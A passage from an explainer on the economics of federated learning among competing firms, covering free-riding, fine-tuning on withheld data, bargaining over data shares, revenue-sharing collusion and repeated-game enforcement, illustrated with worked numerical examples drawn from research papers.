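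The proof of an upper limit also requires the firm with more data to have a car at least as good as its rival's. If the weaker carmaker instead holds the 30 units and the stronger one holds 10, the gap is only 2.7 when they train alone and 5 when they federate. Federating then raises combined profit at every γ at which both firms sell cars, so a subsidy can always work.

The form of the payment also matters, because sharing revenue changes the prices that each firm later wants to charge, while a fixed sum agreed in advance doesn't. In the duopoly model of Huang and colleagues, firms that share revenue and are free to coordinate would leave all the customers to the firm with the better model. The researchers warn that this may be illegal collusion, and rule it out in their main analysis.

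### What customers gain

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most customers would have paid for what they buy and what they actually pay. Meng and colleagues prove that it rises whenever the project forms. They call the outcome "All-Win" because both firms must also gain, or they wouldn't have joined.

In the example at γ = 0.3, consumer surplus rises from 130.3 to 152.8. Firm 1's car improves by 0.85 and its price rises by 0.17, while Firm 2's car improves by 3.16 and its price rises by 1.48. Under these demand equations, a firm never raises its price by more than half of its car's improvement, so customers keep at least half of the gain.

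The proof requires only that both cars improve, not that firm 1 profits, so customers would also gain from the projects that firm 1 refuses. At γ = 0.5, customers would gain 24.8 and firm 2 would gain 20.9, but firm 1 refuses because it would lose 0.7. These lost gains are a stronger argument for public encouragement of data pooling than the "All-Win" result, which concerns projects that firms would start anyway.

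It also explains a remark in the later paper, *Federated Learning with Free-Riding in a Duopoly Market*, that fiercer competition does not necessarily benefit consumers. Consumer surplus is 152.8 at γ = 0.3, where the firms federate, and 145.3 at γ = 0.5, where they do not. If they had federated at γ = 0.5, consumer surplus would have been 170.2.

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove a more limited result for quantity competition. Sharing raises total welfare (consumer surplus plus profits) if the two firms' costs differ by no more than γ/6, on a scale where 1 is the highest price any customer would pay.

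### Markets where the smaller firm loses too

The claim that the smaller firm always gains depends on the demand equations. Whenever γ is below 1, customers see some difference between the two cars besides quality, such as styling, so both cars can sell at a profit even when their quality is equal.

In the duopoly model of Huang and colleagues, the two firms' services differ only in accuracy. Customers vary in how much they value accuracy, and each buys from at most one firm. If the customer who values accuracy most would pay 100 for a perfectly accurate service, firms with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 earn revenues of about 7.6 and 1.4. If a shared model gave both firms an accuracy of 0.9, they would undercut each other's prices until both earned nothing. Customers would benefit greatly, but neither firm would agree to the project, and no subsidy could change that.

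Huang, Dachille and Liu (2024), in *When Federated Learning Meets Oligopoly Competition*, found a similar problem with three firms that had 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 examples for training image classifiers. The model all three trained together was the most accurate, but the firms earned the highest revenues by training separately, even though federating cost nothing.

Tsoy and Konstantinov give an example in which the larger firm always refuses to share data. Customers spend a fixed amount on two interchangeable products, however good or cheap these become. If customers spend 100 and unit costs are 4 for the larger firm and 6 for the smaller, the firms earn 36 and 16. If sharing gives them equal costs, each earns 25, no matter how low the costs fall. The smaller firm gains 9 and the larger one loses 11, so the smaller firm doesn't gain enough to subsidize the larger one for sharing. Spending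 on taxis or cars is unlikely to be completely fixed, but the closer a market comes to this, the less a large firm can expect to gain from a better shared model.

When firms compete on accuracy and not on price, the larger firm may have another reason to refuse, the loss of market share. In the model of Colin-Mourre and colleagues, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its accuracy. In the simplest version, market shares are proportional to accuracy, so firms with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 earn 0.457 and 0.257. If full sharing raised both accuracies to 0.9, each firm would earn 0.45. The smaller firm would gain a lot and the larger one would lose slightly, much as in the worked example at γ = 0.5.

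Customers don't always gain from federation either. Huang, Dachille and Liu let each of their three firms reduce the accuracy of its service after training, for instance by adding noise, to make federation attractive to them. The services then differ enough to keep prices up. In an experiment where the firms held 3,000, 3,000 and 2,500 examples, two of them now chose to federate. The accuracy of the best model rose by 20.6% and the firms' total revenue by 14.4%, but consumer surplus fell by 9.8% because prices rose by more than the better service was worth to customers.

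## What changes when withheld data still improves a firm's own model

In the model of Meng and colleagues, firms contribute all their data because withheld data are useless to them. If a firm can instead fine-tune the shared model on all its data, including what it withheld, and fine-tuning works perfectly, contributing data no longer improves its own car, so its best choice is to contribute nothing.

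### Why a firm would contribute nothing

Meng and colleagues do not analyse this case. The calculations below extend their model, keeping its demand equations and price competition and changing only the formula for quality.

Suppose firm i fine-tunes the shared model on its whole holding, and the result is as good as a single model trained on all the data involved. Those data are its own holding, Dᵢ, and whatever its rival contributed, Rⱼ. The quality of its car is then

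Vᵢ = vᵢ + f(Dᵢ + Rⱼ)

Firm i's own contribution, Rᵢ, has dropped out. It now appears only in the rival's quality, Vⱼ = vⱼ + f(Dⱼ + Rᵢ). Profit still rises and falls with the bracket (2 − γ²)Vᵢ − γVⱼ, so contributing one more unit changes the bracket by

−γf′(Dⱼ + Rᵢ)

This is negative for any γ above 0, so firm i earns most by contributing nothing, whatever its rival does. At γ = 0 the firms don't compete, and firm i's contribution doesn't affect its profit. The result holds as long as the learning curve is still rising, even if the firms set quantities instead of prices. Meng and colleagues require every participant to contribute something, so under their rules each firm would contribute as little as it could.

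### A prisoner's dilemma

The worked example has v₁ = 20, v₂ = 15, holdings of 30 and 10, a square-root learning curve and γ = 0.3. Each cell of the table gives firm 1's profit, then firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 contributes all 10 | Firm 2 contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 contributes all 30 | 138.4, 77.5 | 128.4, 78.7 |
| Firm 1 contributes nothing | 144.5, 51.6 | 134.2, 52.6 |

In the bottom left cell, firm 1 downloads a model trained on firm 2's 10 units and fine-tunes it on its own 30. Its car improves by √40, as it would if both firms had contributed everything. Firm 2 gets nothing from the project, so its car improves by only √10.

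The firms face a prisoner's dilemma because each earns more by withholding data, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both withhold than if both contribute. A binding contract or the prospect of dealing with each other again might lead both to contribute.

When both firms contribute, firm 1 can gain 6.0 by withholding its data, but firm 2 can gain only 1.2, because firm 2's 10 units do little for a rival that already has 30. Firm 2 earns 25.9 less if firm 1 stops contributing, whereas firm 1 earns 10.0 less if firm 2 stops, so firm 2 needs the project more but has less data it could threaten to withdraw.

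Above γ = 0.48 the dilemma disappears, but only because firm 1 then prefers training alone to full sharing and so has no reason to regret that nobody contributes.

Meng and colleagues asked whether wary firms might put less information into the pool than standalone training uses. With perfect fine-tuning, the two firms put in nothing, while alone they train on 30 and 10 units. Neither firm's car is worse than it would have been without the project, but both firms lose the improvement they could have had by sharing.

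### When fine-tuning recovers only part of the value

Fine-tuning may well be less effective than including the same data from the start. Let ρ be the fraction of its value that a withheld unit keeps for its owner. Firm i's car then improves as if the firm had trained on

Rᵢ + Rⱼ + ρ(Dᵢ − Rᵢ)

units, which can be called its effective data. At ρ = 0 this is the formula of Meng and colleagues, and at ρ = 1 it is the case above.

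Contributing one more unit adds 1 − ρ to firm i's effective data, because the firm was already getting ρ from that unit. It adds a whole unit to the rival's. If the two firms have the same amount of effective data, they are at the same point on the learning curve and f′ cancels, so the contribution pays only if

1 − ρ > γ/(2 − γ²)

At γ = 0.3 the right side is about 0.16, so contributing more data is profitable if fine-tuning recovers less than 84% of a withheld unit's value. At γ = 0.9 this limit falls to 24%. If the firms commit to quantities, the right side becomes γ/2, and the limit at γ = 0.9 is 55%.

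This condition applies to one more unit of data, so it can mislead a firm deciding whether to contribute its whole holding. The firms have equal effective data only when they withhold equal amounts, as when both contribute everything. A firm that withholds a lot has more effective data than a rival that withholds nothing. It is on a flatter part of the curve, where an extra unit improves its own car less and the rival's more. The first units it contributes may therefore reduce its profit even though the last ones would raise it, so the firm has to compare contributing nothing with contributing everything.

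The next table does this for firm 1 at γ = 0.3, when firm 2 contributes all 10 of its units.

| ρ | Firm 1's profit, contributing nothing | Contributing 15 | Contributing all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 135.3 | 136.5 | 138.4 |
| 0.82 | 139.1 | 138.3 | 138.4 |
| 0.90 | 141.5 | 139.5 | 138.4 |
| 1.00 | 144.5 | 140.9 | 138.4 |

At ρ = 0.82, the condition for one more unit is satisfied when both firms contribute everything, and firm 1 does slightly better contributing all 30 units than contributing 15. But it does better still contributing nothing. Firm 1 contributes everything only if ρ is below about 0.80. Firm 2's limit is slightly higher, at 0.83, so firm 1's limit determines whether both firms contribute everything.

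| γ | Limit on ρ for one more unit to pay, with equal effective data | Limit on ρ for firm 1 to contribute everything in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | firm 1 prefers to train alone |

Both firms contributing nothing is a Nash equilibrium at every value of ρ. A firm can always ignore the shared model and train alone on all its data. If its rival contributes nothing, the shared model is trained only on the firm's own data, so it can't be better than the model the firm would train alone, and contributing could only help the rival. When ρ is below 0.80, both firms contributing everything is also an equilibrium, and it is better for both.

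Imperfect fine-tuning turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, in which firm 1 is willing to contribute if it expects firm 2 to do the same. In the original model, firm 1's expectations did not matter, because contributing everything was best whatever firm 2 did.

### Partial contributions with a privacy cost

In the 2023 duopoly model of Huang and colleagues, which includes fine-tuning, the firms choose their contributions and then set prices, after which customers buy.

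Contributing data has a privacy cost in this model, because an attacker may be able to infer something about a firm's records from the updates it uploads. The cost rises with the amount contributed, at a rate that depends on how sensitive the firm is about privacy. Fine-tuning on withheld data doesn't add to this cost, because those data never influence an upload. The researchers set computing and communication costs to zero, reasoning that banks and hospitals have plenty of both resources. A firm that contributes nothing counts as training alone, so a free rider here would have to contribute at least a token amount.

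Revenue depends on the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models. Let A be a firm's own accuracy, B its rival's, and θ the most that any customer would pay for a perfectly accurate service. At the equilibrium prices, the firm's revenue is

4A²(A − B)θ / (4A − B)² if it is more accurate than its rival

AB(B − A)θ / (4B − A)² if it is less accurate

0 if the two are equally accurate

The last line reflects the price war between equally accurate services. With θ = 100 and the rival's accuracy at 0.8, revenue changes with the firm's own accuracy as follows:

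| Own accuracy | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.67 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 0 | 4.13 | 7.81 |

A firm with the weaker model can lose revenue by improving it, because the firm moves closer to its rival, and can gain revenue by improving the rival's model. If its own accuracy stays at 0.6 while the rival's rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its revenue rises from 1.42 to 1.80, because the stronger firm raises its price and leaves more room at the cheap end of the market. Under the demand equations of Meng and colleagues, this never happens. The zero-contribution result therefore depends on the market as well as on fine-tuning. With holdings of 30 and 10, perfect fine-tuning and no privacy cost, the revenue formula of Huang and colleagues gives an equilibrium in which firm 1 contributes nothing and firm 2 contributes everything.

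Their main theorem compares this market with one where each firm has half of the customers to itself but can still train with the other. Competition always lowers the firms' combined profit. It improves the shared model if both firms' privacy sensitivity is below some level, and worsens it if both are above some higher level. The theorem doesn't give values for these levels or cover the range between them.

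The second half makes sense because competition reduces what a firm can earn from a good model, so contributing is no longer worth a large privacy cost. For the first half, the researchers argue that a firm fighting to survive contributes more in order to improve its own model. That argument only works if ρ is below 1, because with perfect fine-tuning a firm's contribution doesn't improve its own model. Another possible reason, which they don't discuss, is that the weaker firm benefits from having a stronger rival. "Better" here refers to the shared model before fine-tuning, which customers don't use.

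### Does an equilibrium exist?

These results describe an equilibrium, so they apply only if one exists. To show that one does, Huang and colleagues use a standard theorem that applies when each firm's profit is quasi-concave in its own contribution. This means that as a firm contributes more, its profit may rise and then fall, but may not fall and then rise again.

Their own revenue formula can violate that condition. Suppose again that the firms hold 30 and 10 units of data, that fine-tuning is perfect, and that firm 2 contributes nothing. As firm 1 raises its contribution from 0 to 30 units, firm 2's effective data grow from 10 to 40. Firm 1's revenue falls to zero when it contributes 20 units, because both firms then have 30 units of effective data. If firm 1 contributes more, firm 2 has more effective data, and firm 1's revenue rises again as it becomes the cheaper, less accurate firm.

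The existence argument works only if a firm's choice can never change which firm has the more accurate model or make the two equally accurate. The researchers do not assume this, and it does not follow from their assumptions that accuracy rises at a falling rate and privacy costs rise at a constant or growing rate.

This gap in the argument does not prove that equilibria are missing. The example above has one, and two firms with equal holdings and no privacy cost have at least two, since either firm can contribute everything while the other contributes nothing. But the theorem about better and worse shared models assumes an equilibrium, which the researchers have not shown to exist in general. Where there are several, the comparison may depend on which one the firms reach.

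### Early experiments with small image sets

Huang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two standard image collections. In the first test, they gave each of two firms 2,600 randomly chosen handwritten digits from MNIST. In the second, they gave each firm 6,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, with a different mix of classes for each firm. Each run had 50 rounds of shared training, and then each firm fine-tuned the model for five passes over all its images.

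In the digit test, firm 1 contributed 10% of its images while firm 2's contribution varied from 10% to 100%. In the photograph test, firm 1 contributed 60%. The researchers ran each combination five times. On average, the fine-tuned models were better than the shared one, and both kinds became more accurate as firm 2 contributed more, with diminishing returns.

These runs also provide some indirect evidence about ρ. Firm 2 fine-tuned on the same 2,600 digits however much it had contributed. If withheld images had kept their full value, its final accuracy would not have depended on its contribution. The reported rise in accuracy suggests that they lost some of that value. But Firm 2 fine-tuned for only five passes, and a firm that wanted to exploit its withheld data would presumably train for longer.

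The researchers then put the measured accuracies into their market model and computed the equilibria. On the digits, competition cut the firms' combined profit by more than 80% at one level of privacy sensitivity. At half that sensitivity, competition produced a better shared model than separate markets did, as the theorem predicts for low privacy costs. The accuracies were measured, but the customers, prices and privacy costs were assumed. The experiments used two firms with a few thousand images each, so they are best read as early, small-scale checks on the shape of the learning curve.

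### Sharing revenue, and the collusion problem

Huang and colleagues propose that the firms combine their revenues and divide the total. A firm that receives part of its rival's revenue loses less when it improves the rival's product, so it has less reason to withhold data.

In the worked example with perfect fine-tuning, combined profit is 186.8 if neither firm contributes, 196.1 if only firm 2 does, 207.1 if only firm 1 does and 215.9 if both do. If the firms kept charging the same competitive prices and split the total in fixed proportions, each would want to contribute everything. But an equal split would give firm 1 108.0, less than the 134.2 it earns alone. Both firms gain only if firm 1 receives between about 62% and 76% of the total.

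Huang and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the revenue:

- equal shares
- shares proportional to the data each firm contributed
- shares based on how much accuracy the shared model would lose without the firm's data
- shares based on the Shapley value, which averages what a firm's data add over the different orders in which the firms could join

All four rules improved the shared model in the digit experiments, by up to 25.7%, and in one setting combined profit was more than four times as high as without sharing. Proportional shares tended to produce the best shared model because they reward every extra unit of data equally, while the two accuracy-based rules reward each extra unit less than the one before.

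Proportional shares also reward a firm for overstating its contribution. In ordinary federated learning, the server receives only model parameters and each firm's reported count of training examples. The researchers assume that contracts or regulation make contributions known to both firms, and that secure hardware can detect fabricated or duplicated data.

A more serious problem is that revenue sharing can raise prices. Suppose the two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6 and θ is 100. When the firms compete, they charge about 12.3 and 4.6, and 92% of customers buy from one of them. When they share revenue, the better firm charges 40 and sells to half of the customers, while the least demanding half buy nothing. The other firm sells nothing and earns only its share of the revenue. Total revenue rises from about 9 to 20.

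The gains that Huang and colleagues report from revenue sharing assume that the firms can't collude in this way. That assumption is demanding because the firms don't need a secret agreement to reach the high price. That price is an equilibrium even when each firm sets its own, since none has an incentive to take customers from a rival whose revenue it shares. To prevent this, a regulator would have to stop firms from acting on an incentive that their contract created.

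In their later work with three firms, Huang and colleagues dropped revenue sharing for this reason and relied on differences in accuracy. *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (2024) instead proposes a training algorithm for two competing firms that guarantees neither loses revenue by taking part. The algorithm steers the firms towards the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains relative to no agreement. The firms don't pay each other, so their pricing incentives stay as they were.

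### How much fine-tuning recovers in practice

Whether firms would withhold data depends heavily on ρ, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured it directly for competing firms. Researchers have mostly asked whether fine-tuning helps a firm that has already contributed everything. *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) found that many participants' own models beat the shared model on their data, and that adapting the shared model locally made it the better choice for all of them. That makes fine-tuning attractive, but it doesn't show how much a firm gains by fine-tuning on data it withheld from the shared model.

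The closest recent evidence comes from language models. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at DatologyAI, compares two ways to use a specialised dataset of about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). In the first, which resembles withholding data, the team trained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of general text and used the specialised data only for fine-tuning. In the second, which resembles contributing data, they also mixed the specialised data into the general training and repeated it many times.

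Mixing the specialised data in from the start lowered the final prediction error by 2.0% for music notation, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. It also raised accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics problems by up to 6 percentage points. The team continued fine-tuning for as long as it helped, so the difference was not due to too few passes over the data. They found that a model trained only on a small specialised dataset soon begins to memorise it, and that mixing in a large amount of other text slows this.

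These results suggest that ρ is below 1. They don't give its value, because a 2% lower error could correspond to a small or a large amount of extra data, depending on how flat the learning curve is. The setting also differs from a duopoly, since there was more than 600 times as much general text as specialised data, while two carmakers might hold similar amounts of data.

The team attributes the small gain for chemistry to chemistry text being closer to ordinary web text. If the same pattern holds for federated learning, fine-tuning would recover more of a withheld unit's value when the firms' data are alike. Firms with similar data, such as two carmakers whose fleets drive the same roads, would then have the most reason to withhold it. This is a conjecture, and it conflicts with the natural expectation that similar firms make the easiest partners.

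Fine-tuning also has a cost, which the calculations above leave out. Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık (2026), in *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?*, simulated 20 participants and compared six options, from using the shared model unchanged to retraining all of it. On CIFAR-10, retraining a large part of the model was best for 53% of participants when their data differed greatly and cost was ignored. With more similar data and a heavy weight on cost, using the shared model unchanged was best for every participant. A high cost would discourage withholding, since a firm that doesn't fine-tune gains nothing from the data it kept back. However, the cost measure in these tests is a relative score, and a carmaker with its own computing centre may hardly notice the expense.

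Measuring ρ would take only a small addition to existing tests. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned on financial and medical data with all the data in one place, through federated learning, and by each institution alone. A fourth group of institutions could contribute half of their data to the shared training, then fine-tune the shared model on all of their data. Their accuracy could be compared with that of institutions that had different amounts of data and contributed all of it. This would show how many contributed examples a withheld one is worth.

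## Agreements to share part of the data

When a firm can fine-tune on all the data it holds, its contribution helps only its rival, so two firms that decide separately both contribute nothing. Under a binding agreement, each firm gives data only if the other does, so contributing gets it access to its rival's data. The firms then have to agree on how much each contributes. Suppose firm 1 holds D₁ units of data and contributes R₁ of them, and firm 2 holds D₂ and contributes R₂. Each firm keeps full use of its own data, so firm 1's model is as good as one trained on D₁ + R₂ units, and firm 2's is as good as one trained on D₂ + R₁.

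### Bargaining over fractions

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's first model, the taxi companies had to share all their data or none. In a second version, the two companies negotiate what fraction of their data each will share. They compete by committing to quantities of rides, and data lower the cost of a ride, which is a + b/n^β as before. The predicted deal is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two companies' gains. Economists like this solution because it is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, including that no other deal is better for both firms and that firms in identical positions gain equally.

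The deal changes the two firms' costs through these quantities:

s₁ = 1/D₁^β − 1/(D₁ + R₂)^β

s₂ = 1/D₂^β − 1/(D₂ + R₁)^β

Firm 1 saves bs₁ per ride and firm 2 saves bs₂. As long as these savings are small, firm 1's profit rises in proportion to 2s₁ − γs₂ and firm 2's in proportion to 2s₂ − γs₁.

If both firms were holding something back, both savings could grow in the same proportion, and both firms would gain. At least one firm therefore contributes everything. It is firm 2, the smaller one, because its data are worth less to a rival that already has plenty. That fixes s₁, and the product of the two gains is then largest when s₂ = k × s₁, where

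k = (4 + γ²) / (4γ)

At γ = 0.5, firm 1 would gain from any deal in which firm 2 saves less than 4 times as much as firm 1, and firm 2 would gain from any deal in which it saves more than 0.25 times as much as firm 1. The bargain is halfway between these limits, at k = 2.125.

Solving for firm 1's contribution gives the fraction in Theorem 6.2 of the paper:

R₁/D₁ = (D₂/D₁) × {[1 − k(D₂/D₁)^β (1 − (D₁/(D₁ + D₂))^β)]^(−1/β) − 1}

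Firm 1 contributes all its data if, even then, firm 2 would save less than k times as much as firm 1. The table applies the formula to D₁ = 100, γ = 0.5 and β = 1.

| Firm 2's holding, all contributed | Firm 1's contribution | Pool | Data behind firm 1's model | Data behind firm 2's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 (0.2%) | 10.2 | 110 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 27 (27%) | 77 | 150 | 77 |
| 60 | 55 (55%) | 115 | 160 | 115 |
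| 70 | 100 (100%) | 170 | 170 | 170 |

In the first row, firm 2 shares 10 units of data and receives 0.2 in return. Firm 2 still saves more than firm 1, because the learning curve is so steep at 10 units that 0.2 more helps firm 2 more than 10 more helps a firm with 100. In practice, the savings from a deal this small might not cover the legal fees.

Firm 2 gets a much better deal when it holds 50 units. If the firms could share only everything or nothing, firm 1 would neither gain nor lose by sharing with a rival of this size, and would refuse any smaller one. When firm 1 shares 27 units instead, both firms gain. The pool of 77 units is smaller than firm 1's own holding, yet both firms end up with better models than they could train alone. As firm 2's holding grows further, the fraction of its data that firm 1 shares rises quickly, reaching 100% when firm 2 holds about 69 units.

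Firm 1 contributes a smaller fraction of its data when competition is stronger (higher γ). When firm 2 has 50 units of data, firm 1 contributes everything if γ is below about 0.25, 66% at γ = 0.3 and 14% at γ = 0.9. A harder learning task (lower β) raises the fraction, and at γ = 0.5, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises it from 27% to 45%. Tsoy and Konstantinov solve only the case of quantity competition, but the same argument works for price competition if 2 − γ² replaces 2 in the two gains. At γ = 0.5 and β = 1, firm 1 would then contribute 23% instead of 27%.

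The formula is an approximation for small data-related costs, with b well below 1 − a, the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of a ride with a perfect model. (The theorem gives the limit as b < 5(1 − a), but the proof requires 5b < 1 − a.) The approximation remains fairly accurate when these costs are not very small. For example, if firm 2 holds 50 units and imperfect models add 10% of this gap to firm 1's costs and 20% to firm 2's, maximising the exact product gives a contribution of 28%.

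The firms in this model can trade data only for data. When data-related costs are small, their combined profit is highest if both share everything, so firm 2 could do better by offering firm 1 money for the data it keeps back. Consent rules can instead reduce sharing. If only a fifth of firm 1's customers allow it to share their records, firm 1 can't contribute more than a fifth of its data, even if the formula gives a larger share.

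### The same percentage gain for every firm

Colin-Mourre and colleagues reach a similar division of data in a market where firms compete on accuracy and not on price. A customer first chooses which firm to visit and then either accepts its offer or leaves. Firm i attracts a market share of

mᵢ = P(Nᵢ)^r / [sum of P(Nⱼ)^r over all the firms + P₀]

Here Nᵢ is the amount of data firm i has after sharing, and P(Nᵢ) is the accuracy of a model trained on it. The exponent r measures how strongly customers react to differences in accuracy, and P₀ measures how attractive firms outside the agreement are to customers. A visitor accepts the offer with probability P(Nᵢ), so profit in this model is market share times accuracy.

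Full sharing would make every firm equally accurate and eliminate the largest firm's lead. The researchers instead propose a contract that raises every firm's profit by the same percentage. In this model, that happens only if every firm's accuracy rises by the same factor. The ratios between the firms' market shares then stay the same, and no member loses customers to another.

The common factor can rise only until one firm has received all the others' data. The largest firm reaches this limit first because it started with the highest accuracy and needs the most data to raise it by a given percentage. Each smaller firm receives just enough data to raise its accuracy by the same factor as the largest firm.

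Suppose the two carmakers, with 64 and 36 units, get accuracy √n/20 from n units, so they start at 40% and 30%. Firm 1 reaches 50% with all 100 units, which is 1.25 times its starting accuracy. Firm 2 is entitled to the same factor, which takes it to 37.5%. It needs 56.25 units to reach that accuracy, so it receives 20.25 of firm 1's 64. If r is 1 and there are no outside firms, both profits rise by 25%.

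| | Firm 1's accuracy | Firm 2's accuracy | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 40% | 30% | 0.229 | 0.129 |
| Equal-gain contract | 50% | 37.5% | 0.286 | 0.161 |
| Full sharing | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that when a contract gives at least one firm all the data, as this one does, no other contract can make one firm better off without hurting another. The amounts shared under this contract also don't depend on r or P₀, so firms that disagree about how customers behave can still agree on how much to share.

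Equal percentages are a choice that favors the larger firm. Under the contract, firm 1 gains almost twice as much as firm 2 in absolute terms. Full sharing would nearly double firm 2's profit and still raise firm 1's by 9%, so a small firm with some bargaining power might hold out for more than the contract gives it.

### Why hiding data doesn't pay

The contract depends on how much data each firm declares. A firm could declare less than it has, collect its allotment, and add that to all the data it has. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm never gains by doing this if the learning curve is concave, meaning that data have diminishing returns.

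If firm 1 declares only 49 of its 64 units, it still receives all 36 of firm 2's and still reaches 50% accuracy. But the common factor, which is calculated from the declared figures, rises to √85/√49, or 1.32, because the same extra data improve accuracy by a larger percentage when the starting dataset is smaller. This entitles firm 2 to an accuracy of 39.5% instead of 37.5%, so hiding data helps firm 1's rival without improving firm 1's own accuracy.

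If firm 2 declares 25 units instead of 36, it receives 9.8 instead of 20.25, and its accuracy falls from 37.5% to 33.8%. Firm 1's accuracy also falls, from 50% to 47.2%, but firm 2's profit still drops from 0.161 to 0.141.

In the researchers' version, every firm sends a copy of its declared data to a trusted central pool, which hands out the allotments, so a firm can't easily declare more than it has. The researchers leave open what happens in arrangements without such a pool, such as federated learning. Their formula suggests that the largest firm would exaggerate. If firm 1 could claim 100 units without producing them, the common factor would fall to 1.17 and firm 2 would reach only 35%, while firm 1 would still reach 50%.

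A federated version would also need to give the firms models of different quality. The server could do this by weakening some firms' copies, as Karimireddy and colleagues propose for participants that contribute too little.

### The test on hotel bookings

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested this contract on Expedia's records. They drew 500,000 records at random and kept the roughly 41,000 that ended in a booking. They then trained models on between 100 and 20,000 bookings to predict the group of hotels a customer would choose. Each model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The test had three versions, which counted a prediction as correct if the booked group was the model's first guess, among its first three, or among its first five. For each version, they averaged the results of 20 models at each of 20 dataset sizes to produce a learning curve.

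The researchers next divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms. Each firm held 90%, 75% or 60% as many as the next larger one. The gain in profit ranged from 8%, with two firms, unequal holdings and five guesses, to 68%, with several firms, similar holdings and a single guess.

The learning curves are real, but the firms and the rule for market shares are assumptions. Gains also rose with the number of firms, which the researchers call an artificial result because the total stayed at 20,000 bookings, so each firm started with less data when there were more firms. In the most unequal two-firm case, the firms held 12,500 and 7,500 bookings, so the results are little guide to a market leader with ten times its rival's data.

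The measured curves were not exactly concave, so the proof about hiding data didn't strictly apply. The researchers therefore searched for cases where firms could profit by lying. A firm lying alone could gain at most 0.0380% of its profit. When two firms lied at once, one of them could gain up to 1.4163%. Gains this small would hardly justify the risk of getting caught. Both figures come from the case with ten very unequal firms and five guesses. The smallest firm there held only about 80 bookings, fewer than the researchers had measured, so they extended the curve down to zero.

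### Repeated rounds as enforcement

A court can enforce a contract only if it can tell when a firm has broken it. Firms that expect to train together many times can also enforce a deal themselves, because each can stop contributing if the other does.

The prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, with holdings of 30 and 10 and γ = 0.3, shows how much patience this takes. Firm 1 earns 138.4 per round if both contribute, 144.5 in a round when it alone withholds, and 134.2 per round once neither contributes. Suppose the profits are the same in every round, and each firm will stop contributing for good if the other withholds once, a strategy called a grim trigger. Firm 1 then keeps contributing if it values a unit of profit in the next round at more than

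(144.5 − 138.4) / (144.5 − 134.2) = 0.59

of a unit now. For firm 2, the same calculation gives 0.05. If a round is a yearly software release, most firms are patient enough.

In practice, rounds differ because data accumulate and each new batch improves the model less. Bi, Gupta and Yang (2024), in *Understanding Partnership Formation and Repeated Contributions in Federated Learning*, model this as a repeated game. In every round, two participants each collect the same amount of new data and decide whether to contribute it at a fixed cost. The participants don't compete for customers, so the cost represents things like privacy risk.

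They find that participants must not be too patient, even though patience normally helps cooperation. A very patient participant gives great weight to distant rounds, when the model is already good and new data add little, but contributing is as burdensome as ever.

They also consider a penalty in which the server withholds the shared model from anyone who didn't contribute in that round. This only delays access, since a participant that returns in the next round gets a model that reflects all the data contributed so far.

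The next table gives the highest cost per round at which each arrangement works, calculated from the conditions in the paper's online appendix. It assumes a square-root learning curve and 100 new units of data per participant per round, so pooling raises the value of the first model from 10 to 14.1. "Patience" is the present value of one unit of benefit in the next round. Under tit-for-tat, a participant withholds data for one round after its partner does, then contributes again.

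| | Patience 0.5 | Patience 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership beats training alone | 2.79 | 1.18 |
| Grim trigger prevents withholding | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Tit-for-tat prevents withholding | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Server's penalty prevents withholding | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| Server's penalty and grim trigger together | 2.79 | 1.18 |

At a patience of 0.5 and a cost of 2.5, both participants would gain from the partnership, but neither the partner's threat nor the server's penalty alone would sustain it. Combining the server's penalty with a grim trigger sustains the partnership whenever it is worth forming. Weaker measures are sometimes enough. For example, at a patience of 0.9, tit-for-tat prevents withholding at any cost the participants would accept.

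Bi and colleagues find that when the participants collect different amounts of data, they cooperate if and only if the one with more data is willing. The participant with more data also decided the outcome when the choice was to share everything or nothing.

*Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2021) studies a repeated game among many organisations and also finds that they must be patient enough for cooperation to last. In its simulations, a cooperative strategy reduced the number of free riders by up to 99.3% and increased the amount of training data by up to 82.3%.

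All these results assume that the partnership continues and that the other firms notice when one withholds data. Bi and colleagues interviewed four researchers and practitioners, who doubted both assumptions. They said that most partnerships dissolved after producing one model and that participants sometimes contributed only part of their information. They knew of no systematic way to enforce contributions and relied on goodwill. Four interviews are a small sample, but firms that don't expect to work together again can't deter withholding by threatening to stop contributing in the future.

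### Getting participants to report their costs truthfully

A server could instead fine participants that contribute too little. It then needs to know how much is enough, and Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, use the amount that each participant would choose if it trained alone. Suppose a participant's total loss from an imperfect model and the expense of data is

1,600/n + c × n

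where n is the amount of data in training and c is the participant's cost per unit. With c = 1, it would use 40 units alone. If others already contribute 60, however, its best choice is to contribute nothing. It then loses 26.7, compared with 56 if it adds its own 40. The fine is designed to make 40 units the best choice again.

The participant can get around this by lying about its cost. If it reports c = 4, the server sets its required contribution at only 20 units and fines it for contributing more or less.

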